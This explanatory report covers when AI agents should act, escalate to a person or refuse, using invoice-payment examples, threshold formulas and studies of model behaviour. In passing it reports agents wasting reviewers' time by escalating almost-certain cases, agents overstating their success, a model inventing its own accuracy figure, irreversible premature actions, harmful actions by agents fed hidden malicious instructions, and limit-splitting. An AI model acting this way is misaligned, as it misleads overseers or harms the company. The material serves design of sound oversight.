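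Jensen and Meckling call this restricted version a line budget, and argue that it can still be right if someone higher up has the knowledge needed to make the substitution. For example, the logistics director may know that moving freight off the railway would make another division lose its volume discount, which the agent's own results wouldn't show.

Rules similarly remove options before anyone has seen the case. Jensen and Meckling point out that unless whoever writes a rule is omniscient, it will remove some of the best options along with the bad ones. Suppose the company forbids the agent to pay any invoice that exceeds its purchase order. The rule blocks 100 invoices a month. Four of them are wrong, and blocking those saves $8,000. The other 96 are legitimate, perhaps because the purchasing department agreed to a fuel surcharge by phone. If blocking a legitimate invoice costs $50 in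 delays and phone calls, the rule costs $4,800 a month and is worth having. If it costs $100, the rule costs $9,600, which is more than it saves.

The company could instead treat any invoice above its purchase order as an escalation trigger. Reviewing all 100 invoices would cost $2,000, and if the manager judged them correctly, the company would save the same $8,000 without turning away any legitimate supplier. The trigger is better than the ban whenever wrongly blocking an invoice costs more than about $21.

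Outright bans suit actions that are almost never in the company's interest, such as Jensen and Meckling's examples of theft and embezzlement. For the invoice agent, an equivalent might be paying an account that the agent itself added to the supplier file. Bans also work when whoever writes the rule already has the relevant knowledge.

Aghion and Tirole reach a compatible conclusion in a footnote about an action that the subordinate likes but that loses the superior money. The contract should rule the action out if both know this in advance, and give the superior a later veto if they find out only afterward. The company might therefore ban payments to accounts the agent has added, and keep a one-day veto over payments for disputed deliveries, because it can't tell beforehand which of those will turn out badly.

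An agent can also get around a limit on each action by splitting one action into several. If it may pay up to $1,000 without approval, it can pay a $4,500 bill in five parts. This can happen without the agent intending it, because a supplier who knows the limit can send five invoices. A second limit, on total payments to each supplier per month, would prevent this. How high to set such limits depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, which the next section covers.

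Limits set which decisions an agent may make, which *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) calls its authority. They don't set how independently the agent makes those decisions, which the paper calls its autonomy. For example, two agents may both be allowed to reorder up to $10,000 of stock, but one might consult a planner each time while the other never does. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulated beer supply chain, in which each business orders from the next one up the chain. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs overall, but businesses far from the final customer benefited from more autonomous agents, while those close to the customer did worse with them. This is a reason to be wary of copying one department's settings to another, although a simulated game can't show a company where to set its limits.

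### When the agent gathers the evidence and a person decides

A company can also have an AI agent gather information and leave the decision to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) provides the best evidence on this arrangement, from a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's standardised test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

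In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, although most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, so the higher offer rate wasn't simply a result of lower standards. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

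The transcripts suggest that the AI collected more of the information recruiters wanted. It covered more topics on average, and its interviews had more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews. But about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%.

Recruiters gave the interview score less weight, and the language test more, when the AI had conducted the interview. Among walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted the interview, but by only about 7 points when the AI had. Recruiters may have trusted the AI less, or may have found it harder to judge somebody they had never spoken to.

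The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Recruiters who conducted interviews also decided on those applicants, whereas the people who judged AI interviews had not taken part in them. Some of the AI's advantage could come from having one party ask the questions and another assess the answers, which a company could arrange with two humans. Testing this would require another group in which one recruiter interviewed and a different one decided.

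The arrangement also shifted waiting time from before the interview to after it. Among successful applicants who interviewed remotely, the AI reached them sooner, but the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days, compared with 2.58 days when a recruiter did the interview. The median for the whole process was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter. An invoice agent that assembles a perfect file on every dispute could similarly leave the accounts manager with more files than she can read.

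Whoever gathers the evidence for a decision can change the outcome, even if someone else decides. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) compared recruiters who saw only a candidate's résumé and its score with others who also saw a report on the candidate's interview with an AI. Those who saw the report chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger AI-assessed skills. This may well be an improvement, but it gives the AI some real authority over who gets the job. Recruiters who can listen to the interview recording, as those in Jabarian and Henkel's study could, can check what a summary has left out.

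In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Interviews for those roles are more like a warehouse dispute with a standard set of questions than a negotiation with the company's largest supplier.

### When the agent may grant but only a person may refuse

In some decisions, one kind of error does more harm than the other. Several American health insurance rules therefore let software approve a treatment but allow only a clinician to refuse it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity, but does not restrict approvals in this way. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026)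 reports that more states were adopting rules on AI in coverage decisions by July 2026.

The US government applies the same principle in WISeR, a trial in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Private companies use AI to help assess whether certain treatments meet Medicare's criteria. The trial began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031, though HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* describes moves in Congress to repeal it. *WISeR Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can withhold payment from those that perform badly.

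This arrangement can save a lot of human time, depending on how often the agent recommends refusal. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that insurers refused between 2% and 25% of requests in 2025. At those rates, clinicians would have to review 200 to 2,500 of every 10,000 requests, plus those that the software recommended refusing but they granted.

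But a clinician who sees only proposed refusals can't correct a mistaken approval. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests don't meet the criteria, and the software proposes to refuse 80 of these along with 40 valid ones. A careful clinician who reviews all 120 could approve the 40 valid requests, but would never see the 20 invalid ones that the software approved. Repeated applications add to the problem. If the software has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a request each time someone rewords and resubmits it, and these chances are independent, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of success. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, according to the agency's answers as posted by Warren County in New Jersey, so it would be sensible to check a sample of approvals too.

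Requiring a person to make every refusal also doesn't stop the software from leaving a request undecided. For someone waiting for treatment, a month of requests for further documents can be as bad as a refusal. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients have complained of such red tape in WISeR. Their accounts don't establish how common the problem is or how much of it the AI causes, but they show why the right to delay needs a limit too. Under California's law, AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, as Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* explains.

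Doctors in WISeR can avoid waiting for prior authorisation by treating the patient first. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a claim without prior authorisation goes to medical review before payment. Medicare has not yet paid at that point, so a refusal costs it little, but the doctor has already performed a treatment that can't be undone and may not be paid for it. A company that designs a veto window should therefore count its suppliers' and customers' costs as well as its own.

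People may also find a refusal easier to accept from a human. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. This doesn't show that the manager's decisions were more accurate. Applicants might think just as well of an employer whose manager signed every rejection without reading it, as long as they didn't know.

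For the invoice company, the opposite asymmetry usually makes more sense. If the agent wrongly holds an invoice, the supplier complains and the company pays a few days late. If it wrongly pays one, the company may lose $2,000 and hear nothing about it. The agent could therefore hold any payment to a new bank account, but only the accounts manager could release it. The exception is a small supplier that needs the money to pay its staff on Friday, because wrongly holding its invoice could harm the supplier more than a wrong payment would harm the company.

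## Calculating when an agent should escalate

An agent should escalate a case when a review is likely to save the company more than it costs. The calculation requires the cost of a review, the loss from an error, and the probability that the agent is right.

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a review. If the agent acts, the company can expect to lose (1 − p)L. If it escalates to a manager who is always right, the company pays c. Escalating is cheaper when

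p < 1 − c/L.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. For the invoices, c/L is $20/$2,000, or 0.01, so the threshold is 0.99. If the agent is 98% likely to be right about a payment, the expected loss is $40, so a $20 review is worthwhile. At 99.5%, the expected loss is $10, so the agent should pay without a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimates of p are accurate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

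Managers make mistakes too. If the manager is right with probability q, escalating costs c plus an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and the agent should escalate when

p < q − c/L.

With q at 0.98, the threshold for the invoices falls to 0.97. An agent that is 97.5% likely to be right should now pay, because acting has an expected cost of $50, compared with $60 for escalating. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

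The threshold never rises above q, however much money is at stake. For a $50,000 payment it is 0.9796, so if the agent is 98.5% likely to be right, sending the case to this manager would make the average result worse. To improve on the agent's decision, the company would need a more accurate reviewer, perhaps two people who check different documents.

The relevant q is the manager's accuracy on the cases the agent escalates, which are likely to be harder than average, and it varies from case to case. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's priority for review should depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about an error, as well as on how likely and how costly the error is. In the notation here, a review is worth (q − p)L − c. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of a smudged figure, and the manager, looking at the same scan, would be right 91% of the time. The review gains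 nothing after its cost. If the agent is 96% sure about a disputed delivery, and the manager can raise that to 99.5% by phoning the warehouse, the review is worth $50, so the manager's time is better spent on the delivery even though the agent is surer about it. The gain from ranking cases this way may be modest. On the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of the answers, and the advantage on another measure depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can correct.

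If the agent can refuse an invoice as well as pay it or ask the manager, it needs two thresholds. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $200 in lost goodwill and phone calls, and the manager is always right. Refusing is cheaper than a review if the invoice has less than a 10% chance of being valid, and paying is cheaper if it has more than a 99% chance. The agent should escalate anything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. An agent that can't tell 99.3% from 99.8% can still correctly decide to pay, because both are above 99%.

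### Money limits are the same rule

Most companies set approval limits in money rather than probabilities. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. This is the threshold rule with p held fixed and L allowed to vary. Rearranging it, the agent should escalate when

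L > c/(q − p).

If the agent is right about 98% of invoices and the manager is always right, the limit is $20/0.02, or $1,000. If the manager is right 99.5% of the time, the limit rises to $20/0.015, or about $1,333. These limits hold if the company loses the whole amount of a wrong payment. If it usually recovers 40%, the $1,000 limit rises to $1,000/0.6, or about $1,667.

A single limit works well only if p is similar for every invoice. The table shows how much the correct limit can change when p varies between invoices.

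| Type of invoice | Agent's accuracy | Limit if the manager is always right | Limit if the manager is right 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched invoice from a regular supplier | 99.8% | $10,000 | None |
| Average invoice | 98% | $1,000 | $1,333 |
| Disputed delivery | 90% | $200 | $211 |

With a single $1,000 limit, the agent would escalate a $5,000 matched invoice with an expected loss of $10 and settle a $900 disputed one with an expected loss of $90. In the top row, the agent is more accurate than the second manager, so on these figures a review isn't justified for any invoice amount. A company that still wants one must have another reason, such as deterring fraud by its own staff.

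The reverse mistake is to set one confidence threshold for every amount. If the manager is always right, the threshold should be 0.80 for a possible loss of $100, 0.96 for $500 and 0.998 for $10,000. Lonkar makes the same point about items on a document, since misreading a payable total does more damage than misreading a description.

### The cost of waiting

A review also delays the decision. If the delay costs d, the agent should escalate when p is below q − (c + d)/L. With q at 0.98 and a delay costing $10, the threshold for the invoices falls from 0.97 to 0.965. If waiting forfeits a 2% early-payment discount on a $2,000 invoice, d is $40 and the threshold is 0.95. If a supplier won't release a spare part until it is paid, and the wait costs $300 in lost production, the threshold drops to 0.82.

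These figures need updating. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on software that moderates online content, calculates the cost of review by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly pay. A company can calculate c the same way, but d depends on how many other cases are waiting, and q may fall as the reviewer gets tired. An agent that starts to escalate more often can therefore change the figures that set its threshold.

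### Calibration

The rule relies on the agent's own estimate of p. An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 97% of the payments it rates at 97% should be correct.

Suppose an agent overstates p by 0.03, and its manager is always right. The agent should escalate when p is below 0.99, but it escalates only when p is below 0.96, so it pays the invoices in between without review. If 1,000 invoices a month are spread evenly over that range, 25 of the payments will be wrong and cost $50,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost $20,000, so the agent's overconfidence costs the company $30,000 a month.

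An agent that understates p by 0.03 never gives an estimate above 0.97, so it escalates all 10,000 invoices at a cost of $200,000. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a bias of μ in the agent's estimates lowers its effective threshold by μ, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

Changing the threshold can't always correct the bias. To offset an overstatement of 0.03, the company would have to raise the threshold from 0.99 to 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the agent reports 100% for everything above 97%, its estimate no longer separates the invoices that need a review from those that don't. The correction works with the manager who is right 98% of the time, because the threshold rises only from 0.97 to 1.00.

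Another remedy is to compare the agent's past estimates with the results and adjust new estimates accordingly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three of the best models at the start of 2026 on 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model examined finished work by an agent built on the same model and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when the true success rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro's 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's 61% against 27%. Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating made them less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction worked much better, cutting the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated and actual success rates across groups of similar estimates) from 0.42 to 0.01.

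But the correction could not make GPT better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, because it lowered all the estimates without changing their order. Given one of each, GPT's original estimate was higher for the successful attempt only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding what to escalate. Suppose that 250 of the 10,000 invoices would lead to wrong payments. One agent gives every invoice a 97.5% chance of being paid correctly. A second gives 400 invoices a 50% chance and the other 9,600 a chance of about 99.5%, and 200 of the first group and 50 of the second would be paid incorrectly. Both agents are calibrated. If each escalates every invoice it rates below 99%, the first escalates all 10,000 at a cost of $200,000. The second escalates 400 for $8,000 and makes 50 wrong payments that cost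 $100,000, a total of $108,000.

Both agents have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the result, counting a correct payment as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first agent scores 0.024 and the second 0.015.

A company also has to calibrate the estimate for the whole decision. Lonkar warns that accurate probabilities for individual pieces of text don't guarantee an accurate probability for the document. If an agent has a 99% chance of reading each of ten invoice items correctly, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 90% chance of reading all ten correctly. An agent that compared each item with the 0.99 threshold would pay an invoice it should escalate.

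Checking that an agent deserves a high rating takes many cases. By the formula Lonkar uses, a company needs 299 independent cases with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. At $20 each, the 299 cases would cost the invoice company about $6,000. Several hundred invoices from the same supplier wouldn't count as independent cases, because an agent that can read one of them can probably read them all.

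### Escalating partway through a task

The threshold above applies to an agent that has finished its work and is about to act. But an agent settling a disputed delivery may take 20 steps, and learn more at each one about whether it will succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) calculates when such an agent should stop and hand over. In the paper, a small AI model hands over to a stronger one, but the mathematics would be the same if a manager took over.

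The agent starts with a probability of success and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it observes a sign, such as how uncertain the model was about its next word. It then multiplies its odds of success by the ratio of how often that sign appears in tasks that succeed to how often it appears in tasks that fail. After t steps, the log-odds of success equal the starting log-odds plus the sum of the logs of these ratios. The company has to learn the ratios from past tasks, because a model can be confident and wrong.

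Suppose the invoice agent begins work on a dispute with a 95% chance of settling it correctly, or odds of 19 to 1. It finds that the delivery note is missing, which is four times as common in disputes it gets wrong as in those it gets right. The odds fall to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. It then finds a warehouse photograph of the crates, which is ten times as common in disputes it gets right. The odds rise to 47.5 to 1, or about 98%. The calculation assumes the two signs are independent, given the outcome. If the same clerk lost the note and took the photograph, the agent could be counting some evidence twice.

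At any step, the agent can compare escalating now with finishing the task alone. If T is the total number of steps and each costs κ, it should escalate when its probability of success is below

q − c/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The last term accounts for the cost of the remaining steps, which escalating saves. For the invoice agent, it raises the threshold only from 0.97 to 0.971 if 20 steps remain at 10 cents each. But if five steps remain and each costs $10 because it means waiting a day for a reply, the threshold rises to 0.995.

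This simple rule is flawed because it ignores the agent's option to continue now and escalate later. In the example, the agent would have escalated at 83%, just before finding the photograph. Shaikh's better rule works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of escalating with the cost of taking one more step and then making the best choice. The agent should still escalate below a threshold, but the threshold now accounts for what the agent might learn by continuing.

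Shaikh compared the rules in a simulation of 40,000 tasks with 40 steps each. The small model would get 60% of the tasks right on its own, and the strong model would get 90% right. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each step.

| Rule | Correct answers | Cost of steps and escalations per task | Tasks escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
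| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Rule that looks ahead | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple rule's threshold starts at 0.828, well above the initial 60% chance of success, so it escalates 62% of tasks after the first step. The look-ahead rule's threshold stays below 0.1 for almost the whole task, because another step is cheap and informative, then jumps to 0.75 at the end. When steps are ten times as expensive, the look-ahead rule escalates almost every task immediately. The results in the last two rows are better than the strong model's only because the simulation makes that model equally good at easy and hard tasks, and Shaikh gives this result no weight.

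In the simulation, when 30% of failing tasks look exactly like successful ones, accuracy falls from 95.2% to 85.7% and escalations fall from 47% of tasks to 37%. A drop in escalations can therefore mean that the agent has become worse at noticing its mistakes. Shaikh proves that at the simple rule's threshold, the average extra cost of inaccurate estimates is at most L times their average error. For the invoices, an average error of 0.03 could cost up to $60 per case.

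Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 programming tasks with two real models. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so perfect escalation would have reached at most 83.3%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, with about three escalations for each additional task solved. Letting the small model finish before deciding which tasks to escalate required about 40% more generated text for similar accuracy.

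This experiment supports stopping early, but less strongly than the figures suggest. It measures computing use by the amount of text generated, although the large model has nearly five times as many parameters and so needs more computing for each word. It didn't test the rule that looks ahead. The estimates were also no better than guessing at the start of the task and became more accurate as it went on, so an agent that stops earlier saves more computing but relies on less accurate estimates.

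Shaikh estimated success from the model's internal probabilities. Asking an agent to estimate its own chance of success may work less well. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a task, and found that confidence usually fell as the work went on, by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. Training may improve these estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the final result. In simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

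All these calculations assume that nothing goes wrong until the agent gives its final answer, but agents also act along the way. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. They cancelled first, then discovered there was no suitable seat. An agent should therefore compare its probability of success with the threshold before each step it can't undo, as well as at the end.

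### Triggers that need no confidence estimate

A company can avoid relying on the agent's estimate by choosing triggers that other software can check or that depend on the type of case.

| Trigger | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Large losses, whatever their cause | Frequent small errors |
| Irreversibility | Mistakes the company couldn't repair | Repairable mistakes that nobody notices in time |
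| Unfamiliar case | Confident mistakes about something new | Fraud that imitates a regular supplier |
| Conflicting instructions | Following the wrong one of two instructions | Following a single instruction that is out of date |
| Missing authority | Actions that are not the agent's to take, even if they are sensible | Bad decisions within the agent's authority |

For these triggers, the threshold applies to a group of cases instead of each one. Suppose 200 invoices a month arrive with new bank details. If the manager is always right, reviewing them all pays for itself when more than two would lead to wrong payments. If the manager is right 98% of the time, it pays for itself when more than six would. The company can estimate the number of wrong payments from its records without asking the agent how sure it is.

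*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action: a complete record of how things were before, the ability to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. A supplier payment fails the last two. Deleting a draft note might meet all three if a backup exists.

Whether this trigger is practical depends on the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken through its models appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the actions, almost half of which were in software engineering. For an agent whose job is to pay invoices, the trigger would apply to most of its decisions, so the company would have to combine it with an amount or a confidence threshold.

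An action's consequences can also depend on what the agent did before. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read confidential data could send some of it out in the page request. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of agents that had been exposed to hidden malicious instructions. Requiring approval before every action that changed data would have stopped the agent at 18 of 29 harmful actions. A rule that also considered what the agent had already read would have stopped it at all 29, and would have added nine approval requests to the 1,895 in 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional stops depended on treating web requests as possible leaks, and the replay doesn't show which actions a person would have approved.

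A trigger for unfamiliar cases is needed because an agent's confidence estimates can be unreliable for them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons for a model to decline to answer. A case is ambiguous if similar cases have had different outcomes, and a model trained on those cases may well report low confidence. A case is novel if the model has seen few or none like it, so its confidence estimate is based on little evidence. The first invoice in a new currency is novel even if the agent reports 99.9% confidence. Software can detect some novel cases with simple comparisons, as in IMDA's example of a delivery route twice as long as the median.

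Conflicts often appear only after the agent has started work. Liu and colleagues list eight situations in which an agent should hold back. The agent could detect five of them, including missing details, ambiguous requests and contradictory requirements, from the request or its list of tools. It can discover the other three (failed tools, conflicting evidence and newly apparent risks) only while working. An invoice agent could check the purchase order, the contract and the delivery note before it pays, and escalate if they don't match. This check would miss a wrong price that appeared in all three.

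Missing authority is the easiest of these triggers to enforce, because software can compare the proposed action with a list of permitted ones. IMDA recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers, or when its human supervisors can't be reached. The company loses whatever it would have gained when the agent was right to act, but the agent cannot extend its own authority just by being confident.

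### Questions about the goal

Suppose a small supplier asks for payment three weeks early so it can pay its staff. The agent correctly calculates the effect on the company's cash. Paying early would help keep the supplier in business, waiting would leave more money for an emergency, and nobody has said which matters more.

The agent should escalate this however confident it is. In the threshold formula, p is the probability of being right, which assumes that the company has already decided what counts as right, but here that depends on the manager's choice. The formula also needs a value for L, and the loss from refusing the supplier depends on how much the company cares about the supplier's survival. An agent that chose the goal would therefore also be choosing how much its own mistakes matter. Lonkar leaves weights and acceptable error rates to the people responsible for the work, and wants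 those values set before anyone sees the test results.

Better information doesn't remove this problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separates uncertainty about an AI agent's beliefs from uncertainty about its values, and accurate beliefs are enough to justify delegation only if the agent shares the human's values.

If an agent has seen 300 similar requests and would predict the manager's decision on the next one correctly 99% of the time, the manager has a good reason to let it decide such requests, perhaps up to $5,000, rather than spend $20 each time it asks. That accuracy is a weak reason for the agent to take the right itself, because the manager may want to change the policy, and predictions from past choices would keep the old one in place. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes the ability to revise such boundaries as something the organisation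 ultimately keeps, even when it delegates imperfectly.

Choices of this kind seem to be common. When Anthropic examined why its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of the stops. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Some of the choices offered were no doubt technical ones that the agent could have made itself.

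A question about the goal can also be more worthwhile than it looks, because the answer may cover many later cases. If the manager replies that the company will pay any supplier with fewer than 20 employees up to three weeks early, the agent can apply that decision the next time such a supplier asks.

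## Whether AI agents escalate when they should

Developers train AI models to act, ask or refuse in certain ways before a company gives an agent built on them any instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to make these choices. Anthropic uses the text in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match that vision.

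### What a developer tells its models

If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Anthropic wants it to point out any others it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. This is better than obeying silently. An agent that worked this way would pay the haulier's fuel surcharge as instructed, but also tell the purchasing manager that the contract seems to set a lower limit.

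Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to ask more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks. It also writes that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. An escalation threshold involves the same trade-off, but setting one requires figures for what a review and a mistake cost. Anthropic can't know these for a particular company, so the company has to supply them.

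Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. Refusing such an action differs from escalating it, because a manager's approval wouldn't be enough to allow it. The rule covers irreversible harm, not every irreversible action. A correct supplier payment harms nobody, even if the bank can't recall it. But any payment could be wrong, so Claude still has to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be.

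Claude should also distinguish between people who may give it instructions and text it encounters while working. If a supplier's email tells Claude to use a new bank account, Claude should treat the request as information about what the supplier wants, not as a command. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user. A question from one of those copies might therefore go to another AI instead of a person, unless the company makes sure it reaches somebody with the right to decide.

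Anthropic wants Claude to assume by default that the business deploying it isn't taking part in the conversation. In an automated payment process there may be no user either, so there may be nobody to answer an agent's questions. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance for long tasks and systems with several agents.

### How sure models are before they act

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when models escalate, testing a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The researchers had a record of what people actually did in each case.

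In most runs, the prompt included a clue about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had received loans. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers ran 250 cases in each condition, or 50 when the model had more time to reason.

Each model's implied threshold is the accuracy at which a straight line, fitted to its escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, crosses 50%. The models had no information yet about the cost of an error or an escalation, so no single threshold was correct. Any threshold below 100% would be right for some ratio of error cost to escalation cost, and the last column below gives that ratio, 1/(1 − threshold).

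| Model | Implied threshold | Errors should cost this many times as much as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No ratio is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No ratio is high enough |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line implies that the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The line is a rough summary, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

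The invoice company's threshold is 99% if the manager is always right. If the models behaved the same way with invoices, six of the eight would pay too readily. More often than not, they would make a payment that had a 95% chance of being right, accepting an average loss of $100 to save $20. The other two would waste the manager's time by escalating payments that were almost certainly right.

A model's size did not predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. Upgrading an agent to a larger model from the same family could therefore make it escalate much more or much less, even if its instructions stay the same.

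The researchers also removed the clue about accuracy and compared each model's new escalation rate with its earlier ones to infer the accuracy its decisions implied. This implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. For Mixtral 8x7B it was 97%, although the models' actual averages ranged from 75% to 80%. Mixtral still escalated often because its threshold was so high. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. This method is indirect, since a model might also escalate more often just because it has less information.

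In a fifth task, which asked whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, the six models that took part escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the clue about accuracy made little difference. This looks sensible, because a good prediction of what most people would choose doesn't settle what the car should do. But the models may have escalated because the cases involved life and death. The result doesn't show that an invoice agent would escalate a decision about paying a small supplier early, which also raises a question about the company's goals.

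### Teaching a model when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold for acting. They also tried giving the models more time to reason. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
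|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

A model that doesn't know the costs can match the correct rule only by luck, so the first and third columns aren't a fair test of its judgement. The second column is a better test, and it shows that Qwen hardly improved when it was told the costs. It needed time to reason before it could use them. Reasoning more without the costs made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its choices between acting and escalating were no better. A company should therefore give its agent both the costs and time to reason about them, then check whether its behaviour changes.

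Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3% of the time for every dataset and every way of stating the costs, including the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of its training.

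However, the model learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time, because a rough estimate is good enough when errors cost either very little or far more than reviews. When errors cost four times as much as reviews, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. An invoice agent with the same habit would estimate its accuracy at about 80% for every payment, which is below the 99% threshold, and escalate all 10,000 invoices.

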